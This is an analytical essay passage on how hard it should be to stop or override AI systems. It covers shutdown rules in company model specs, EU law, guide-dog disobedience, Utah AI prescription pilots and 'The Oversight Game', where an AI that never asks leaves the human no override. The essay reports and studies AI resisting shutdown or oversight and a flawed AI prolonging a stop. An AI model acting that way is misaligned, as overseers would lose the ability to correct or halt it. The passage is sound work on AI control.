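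Anthropic accepts that Claude might be confident, and even correct, that resisting oversight would do good. But people don't have Claude's evidence, and Anthropic wants them to be able to trust Claude anyway. It therefore wants Claude to prioritize oversight whether or not Claude doubts its own judgement. Anthropic acknowledges that this could have real downsides.

The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* forbids models from adopting the goal of avoiding shutdown. A model that works on its own needs an agreed scope, including a time when it stops unless someone tells it to continue. It must obey valid instructions to stop, and it must also end any processes or other AI agents it has started. That last rule addresses the problem of the heavy machinery.

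In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its models, which runs to 37 pages (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, calls it a constitution of sorts (Reuters, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal (2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). It requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

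Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft was not yet training models on the draft. The company planned to consult the public and publish a revised version towards the end of the year to guide its models from 2027. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes another safeguard, building systems for particular problems and avoiding making them highly autonomous. People would then depend less on the stop.

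None of the three companies proposes making a model harder to stop as it grows more confident. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and a model with a hidden flaw might also have learned the shutdown rule badly.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act relies on human oversight rather than on the system's values. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to override and stop a high-risk system, but only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to stay aware of their own tendency to rely too much on it. Unlike the UN's rule on steering, Article 14 sets no limit on how much effort an override or a stop may take.

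These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

### When stopping does harm

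A stop can be dangerous if it leaves something half done. A surgical robot that froze during an operation could leave a patient bleeding, and a car that halted while overtaking could block the oncoming lane. Soares and colleagues ask whether an AI constructing a building should immediately give up control of its heavy machinery, since doing so could endanger people nearby.

Designers can reduce this danger by making it easy to order a stop and deciding in advance how the machine will carry it out. A surgical robot could hold its instruments still and hand control to the surgeon. A car could have a few seconds to drop back or finish overtaking before giving up control. Both machines would begin the stop as soon as someone ordered it, however confident they were that they should continue.

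This still leaves some judgement to the machine. The car has to decide whether to drop back or go on, and a flawed car may choose badly. A fixed time limit prevents it from postponing the stop indefinitely, but some shutdowns can't be quick. Disposing of dangerous materials could take days, and a flawed AI might treat almost anything as part of the clean-up.

An easy stop also has to leave people able to undo what the machine has already done, which the cutout switches on the Ethiopian Airlines flight did not do.

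### Mistaken and malicious users

The person who stops a machine may be confused or mean harm. If anyone can switch off an alarm, a burglar can too, and a toddler in a self-driving car might press the stop button for fun.

A burglar alarm requires a code so that intruders can't easily switch it off. The owner, who knows the code, can switch off a false alarm just as easily when the sensors strongly indicate a break-in as when they don't. Similarly, a car's designer could give the stop button to a parent or a remote operator instead of making it harder for everyone to press.

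Checking identity can delay or prevent a stop, because the right person may not be there or may forget the code. A stop button that anyone can reach is probably worth some mistaken stops on a factory machine that can crush someone's hand. Restricted access makes more sense for an AI that keeps a hospital's equipment running, since an attacker could do great harm by stopping it.

### The guide dog's refusal

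Guide dogs are the best-known case for a helper that sometimes disobeys. If a blind handler tells a guide dog to go forward when a car is coming, the dog should refuse. Trainers call this intelligent disobedience. Mirsky and Stone (2021), in *The Seeing-Eye Robot Grand Challenge*, propose building a robot that could do a guide dog's work. The robot would need intelligent disobedience too, because if it obeyed every command, it would lead its owner into the road in the same situation.

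The guide dog example is a strong argument against complete obedience, but not against an easy stop, because the handler ordered the dog to go and its refusal kept them both still. A harder case is a robot guide whose owner stops halfway across the road as a car approaches. A robot that kept pulling towards the kerb would be resisting a stop, and it might save the owner's life. But if the owner could let go of the harness at any time, the robot could urge them on without being able to force them.

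The guide dog example therefore supports treating an order to stop differently from an order to do something else. Someone who can only stop an AI can do less damage than someone who can make it carry out any order. A designer could let people stop an AI easily but still have it refuse dangerous commands, much as Anthropic lets Claude refuse a task but not resist shutdown.

The distinction between a stop and a substitution is less useful when stopping a machine forces the person to take over, as cancelling steering assistance does. A pilot who turns off stall protection, for example, may stall the aircraft. In such cases a mistaken stop can do as much harm as a mistaken substitution, so the fifth premise may fail.

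### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever give decision-making power to superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human). Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will do so, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic said it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

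*Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest he favours surrendering human free will. He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) reviews arguments from political theory for both positions. On Joseph Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. People don't have to understand its reasoning as long as they can judge its record. This account would favour letting an AI make medical decisions if its decisions saved more lives than doctors' did. An AI might also handle problems that no existing institution can.

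David Estlund argues that knowing more than other people doesn't give anyone the right to rule them. Philip Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. Rost adds that Raz's test works only while people can judge the authority's record for themselves, and judging it would get harder as AI moved further ahead of them.

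People can delegate a task to an AI and still be able to stop it easily, as when they let it drive but can take back control. Delegation and an easy stop conflict when the AI's record suggests that taking back control would be a mistake. Someone who cares most about results might then want to make the AI harder to stop. Rost responds that people need both a legal right and a technical guarantee that they can shut down a governing AI, and that using this power must not require abilities they lack. If people had to prove a superintelligent AI wrong before stopping it, most of them could never stop it.

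## Other ways to decide how hard an override should be

Even if stopping an AI's action is easy, designers still have to decide how hard it should be to substitute a different one. Suppose an AI sets doses in a hospital, and a pharmacist can reject a dose and order another. A child needs an antibiotic at 10 mg per kilogram, and too much can permanently damage hearing. The child's record gives a weight of 33 kg, so the AI orders 330 mg with 99.9% confidence. The pharmacist believes the child weighs about 15 kg, so they reject the order and enter 150 mg.

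In one version of this invented case, the AI is right that the child weighs 33 kg, and the pharmacist is thinking of another patient. In the other, the child weighs 15 kg, and a nurse entered the weight in pounds. The AI's record, the AI's confidence and the pharmacist's confidence are the same in both versions.

If overrides got harder as the AI's confidence rose, the software might require a second pharmacist's signature here. If nobody were free to sign before the dose was due, the child would get 330 mg, which is the right dose in the first version and more than twice the right dose in the second. Designers could use several other rules to decide how hard the override should be.

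### A measured track record

A hospital could set friction by how often the AI has been right so far. Utah is using a record of this kind to decide how closely physicians must check an AI that prescribes acne treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the three stages of the pilot, which a company called Nolla Health runs:

| Stage | What physicians do |
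|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Up to 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| After that | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

*Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the AI handles only mild and moderate acne and refers severe cases to a doctor. Before the pilot moves to each new stage, the AI must reach 95% agreement with physicians and cause no serious adverse events, and the state must approve the move in writing. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm.

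The checks on Nolla's AI loosen once it has a good record, but the AI doesn't become harder to overrule. Patients can still message a physician at any time. In another Utah pilot, Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, and patients and pharmacists can always ask for a physician's review, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). A hospital that required a second signature to overrule an AI with a good record would be going further than Utah.

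Short records also give only rough estimates. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Even if 500 patients have no serious adverse events, the true rate of such events could still be one in 170. The Utah Department of Commerce set stricter tests for a third pilot, in which an AI from a company called Legion renews psychiatric prescriptions. It requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97% would have about a 13% chance of passing the first test and almost no chance of passing the second.

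How hard an override should be ought to depend on who is usually right when the AI and a person disagree, so agreement is still the wrong measure. Legion's AI passes its first test only if there are four disagreements or fewer, and four cases are too few to show who is usually right. Doctronic's pilot does review each disagreement and score its risk, which could eventually provide that evidence. Physicians who see the AI's answer before forming their own view may also agree too readily, which would inflate the agreement rate.

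A record may not predict performance under new conditions either. News From The States says that Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the Doctronic pilot, but that outside testers had found potential vulnerabilities "under adversarial usage", meaning when someone deliberately tries to make the AI fail. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's suspension. The state refused, mainly because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, a safeguard that later stages relax.

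Public Citizen (2026), an American advocacy group, objects that in such pilots humans end up reviewing the AI's work only from time to time. If Nolla's AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions in a month and five were wrong without causing a reported side effect, reviewers checking a 10% sample would miss all five about 59% of the time.

In the child's case, the AI's record is the same whether the weight is right or wrong. If a good record triggers the signature requirement, the results are the same as with confidence scaling.

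### The harm the person's action could do

Friction could instead depend on how much harm the person's own action might do and whether anyone could undo it. The pharmacist would face little friction in choosing the lower dose, because a nurse can give the rest of the antibiotic later. A pharmacist who wanted to raise a dose from 150 mg to 330 mg would face much more, because nobody can undo an overdose.

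Legion's pilot uses similar criteria to limit the AI. The AI must pass a case to a human clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects, or if the patient asks. These rules apply however confident the AI is in its answer.

A rule based only on the person's action counts the loss from a mistaken override, $L$, but ignores the loss from blocking a warranted one, $K$. If the child had a fast-moving infection, less than half the needed dose could be fatal, so the rule would make the pharmacist's order hard to enter. But if the child weighed 15 kg, making the order hard to enter could lead to an overdose. The rule has to compare the two losses, and it also needs some estimate of who is right, because the severity of an error doesn't show how likely it is.

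### A reason instead of resistance

The software could show the pharmacist its calculation, "10 mg × 33 kg", and then accept whatever the pharmacist decides. This draws attention to the disputed weight, which someone can check by weighing the child. It would help in both versions of the case, because the check would show whether the pharmacist or the record is wrong.

A vaguer reason, such as "consistent with dosing guidelines", would not help anyone find the error and might make the pharmacist accept the overdose. Sargeant and colleagues cite several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was right.

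Warnings about a system's limits can also fail. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending, at sentencing as long as five written warnings came with it. One warning is that the tool's owner keeps its method secret, and another is that some studies have raised doubts about how it classifies minority offenders. Sargeant and colleagues doubt that the warnings make judges much more sceptical, because judges can do little to evaluate such tools and are still influenced by a score once they have seen it. The pharmacist is better placed because a weight is easy to check.

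### A delay that a second input cancels

The software could hold the pharmacist's new order for ten seconds, or send it at once if the pharmacist presses a second button. This would catch slips, such as clicking on the wrong patient, while barely slowing a pharmacist who is sure. The second button should be separate from the first, like the one Rogers proposed for releasing an Airbus's hard limits, so that the pharmacist doesn't press both in one reflex.

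A delay does little to correct a mistaken belief. The pharmacist is equally sure in both versions and would press the second button either way. Someone who sees the same delay fifty times a day may also learn to press both buttons without thinking. Some overrides are also too urgent to delay. If a driver needs half a second to press a second button, a car moving at 30 metres per second travels another 15 metres before the override takes effect.

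### Friction that falls when the person persists

A dosing program could yield to persistence, as the robot arms did. It could ask for a reason after the first rejection and accept a second rejection without one. This makes sense if people who are right persist more often than people who are wrong.

With the objection rates used earlier, a calibrated system at 99% confidence is right in 77% of the cases where someone objects. Suppose 90% of people with a warranted objection try again after meeting friction, and 30% of people with a mistaken one do. The system is then right in only about 52% of the cases where someone tries again. If a third attempt were equally informative, the system would be right in about 27% of the cases that reached one.

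But a third attempt may add no information. A pharmacist who has confused two children will be just as sure each time, so the figure might stay at 52% however often the pharmacist tries. Persistence is weaker evidence about a child's weight than about which cup a person wants, though it is stronger evidence if the pharmacist has checked something between attempts. The reduced friction also doesn't help someone who is right but doesn't try again.

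### Slowing acceptance when the AI is unsure

Sargeant and colleagues analyse selective friction, a yellow flag that appears when the AI is uncertain. This reverses the proposal to make overrides harder when the AI is more confident. A designer chooses a threshold for the entropy, $H(p)$, and the flag appears at or above it. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the software would flag probabilities between about 24% and 76%.

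Both designs favour the machine's answer more as its confidence rises, since one makes a confident answer harder to reject and the other makes an unsure answer harder to accept. They differ most when the machine is confident and wrong. At 99.9% confidence, the entropy is about 0.01, too low for the second design to show the pharmacist a flag, but the pharmacist could enter the lower dose without resistance.

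The flag can also cause bad overrides. Sargeant and colleagues worry most that when a model tentatively predicts a loan applicant will repay, a lender will see the flag and refuse the loan out of prejudice or dislike of uncertainty. They write that most lenders' overrides are no better than random or favour people who are already advantaged, but the study they cite, by Angelova and colleagues, was about bail judges. Models also tend to be less certain about groups that are scarce in their training data, so those groups would get more flags.

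For these reasons, they consider selective friction easier to defend under British discrimination law than withholding uncertain predictions, though not automatically lawful. They leave open whether it improves decisions. As one safeguard, they suggest recording whether people agree or disagree with the model and why. People would then have to give a reason for accepting an answer as well as for rejecting it.

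### When the AI chooses whether to ask

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies an arrangement in which a human can override an AI only if the AI invites it. At each step, the AI has an action ready and chooses either to "play" (go ahead) or to "ask", while the human simultaneously chooses either to "trust" the AI or to "oversee" it. The human can replace the action or shut the AI down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. If the AI plays, it goes ahead even if the human is watching and objects. Overman and Bayati deliberately ruled out forced overrides to study what would lead an AI to ask.

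They prove that if the AI gains by playing instead of asking at some step, the human doesn't lose by it. The proof needs two assumptions:

- **The game is a Markov potential game.** Each side's payoff is a shared score plus a separate part that its own choices can't change. If the AI gains by playing, the shared score must therefore have risen.
- **Asking is a burden.** The separate part of the human's payoff doesn't fall when the AI plays instead of asking. The human's total therefore can't fall either.

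A designer can satisfy both by giving the AI and the human the same reward. In a test on a grid with lava, an unsafe move lowered this shared reward by 50 points, and asking and overseeing each lowered it by 0.1. If oversight always prevents the unsafe move, and ignoring later steps, asking and overseeing raise the expected reward only when the chance of an unsafe move is above $0.2/50$, or 0.4%. An AI that is more than 99.6% sure its move is safe therefore does best to play rather than ask, and the human then has no override. The AI's confidence again determines how hard it is to override, and above that threshold overriding goes from almost effortless to impossible.

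The guarantee weakens if the two sides' interests differ. If each side's reward also contains a private part of up to $\kappa$ points per step, the human could lose as much as

$$\frac{4\kappa}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is the value of a reward one step later as a fraction of its value now. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, as on the grid, and $\kappa$ at only 0.1, that limit is 40 points, nearly as much as the penalty for an unsafe move. The shared reward also requires the designer to specify which actions are unsafe in every situation. A rule against doses above 15 mg per kilogram would not catch the child's overdose if the software checked it against the wrong weight.

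The tests went well within these limits. On the grid, the AI had learned its route before the researchers added three patches of lava, all of them on that route. The overseer could only replace the AI's move with a random safe one. After training, the two avoided the lava and still reached the goal, and the AI asked the overseer on about 28% of steps.

The main test used 144 scenarios in which an AI uses software tools, for example to give guests access to a smart lock. Language models played both the AI and the human. After training, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, so an AI can learn when to ask about risks that researchers have labelled and penalised. The test didn't measure how the AI would handle a risk they had missed, or how a tired human would oversee it.

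### The pharmacist's case under each rule

The table assumes that the infection is slow enough for a nurse to make up for a low dose later, that the AI has a good record, and that its learned estimate of risk in the Oversight Game matches its 99.9% confidence.

| Rule | What the pharmacist faces | Result if the AI is right (33 kg) | Result if the AI is wrong (15 kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scaling | Second signature, nobody free to sign | Right dose | Overdose |
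| Track record | Second signature, nobody free to sign | Right dose | Overdose |
| Harm of the person's action | One click | Dose too low | Right dose |
| Reason shown | The calculation, then a free choice | Right dose after a check | Right dose after a check |
| Delay | Ten seconds or a second button | Dose too low | Right dose |
| Persistence | A request for a reason, then none | Dose too low | Right dose |
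| Selective friction | No flag, one click | Dose too low | Right dose |
| Oversight Game | No override, because the AI doesn't ask | Right dose | Overdose |

Most of the rules get one version right and the other wrong because the case is built so that the AI's confidence, its record, the possible harm and the pharmacist's persistence are the same in both. A rule that uses only those facts must treat the two versions alike. Showing the calculation succeeds because it leads someone to weigh the child, which provides the missing fact. It would fail if the pharmacist ignored the calculation or there were no scales nearby.

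When nobody can check, the choice is between blocking both overrides and allowing both. With the same objection rates as before, a calibrated AI at 99.9% confidence is right in about 97% of the cases where someone objects. Blocking is better on average unless an overdose is more than about 33 times as bad as a low dose that a nurse makes up later. If the AI is right only 99% of the time when it reports 99.9%, that threshold falls to 3.3. Permanent hearing loss is probably more than 3.3 times as bad as a few hours of weaker treatment, and may well be more than 33 times as bad.
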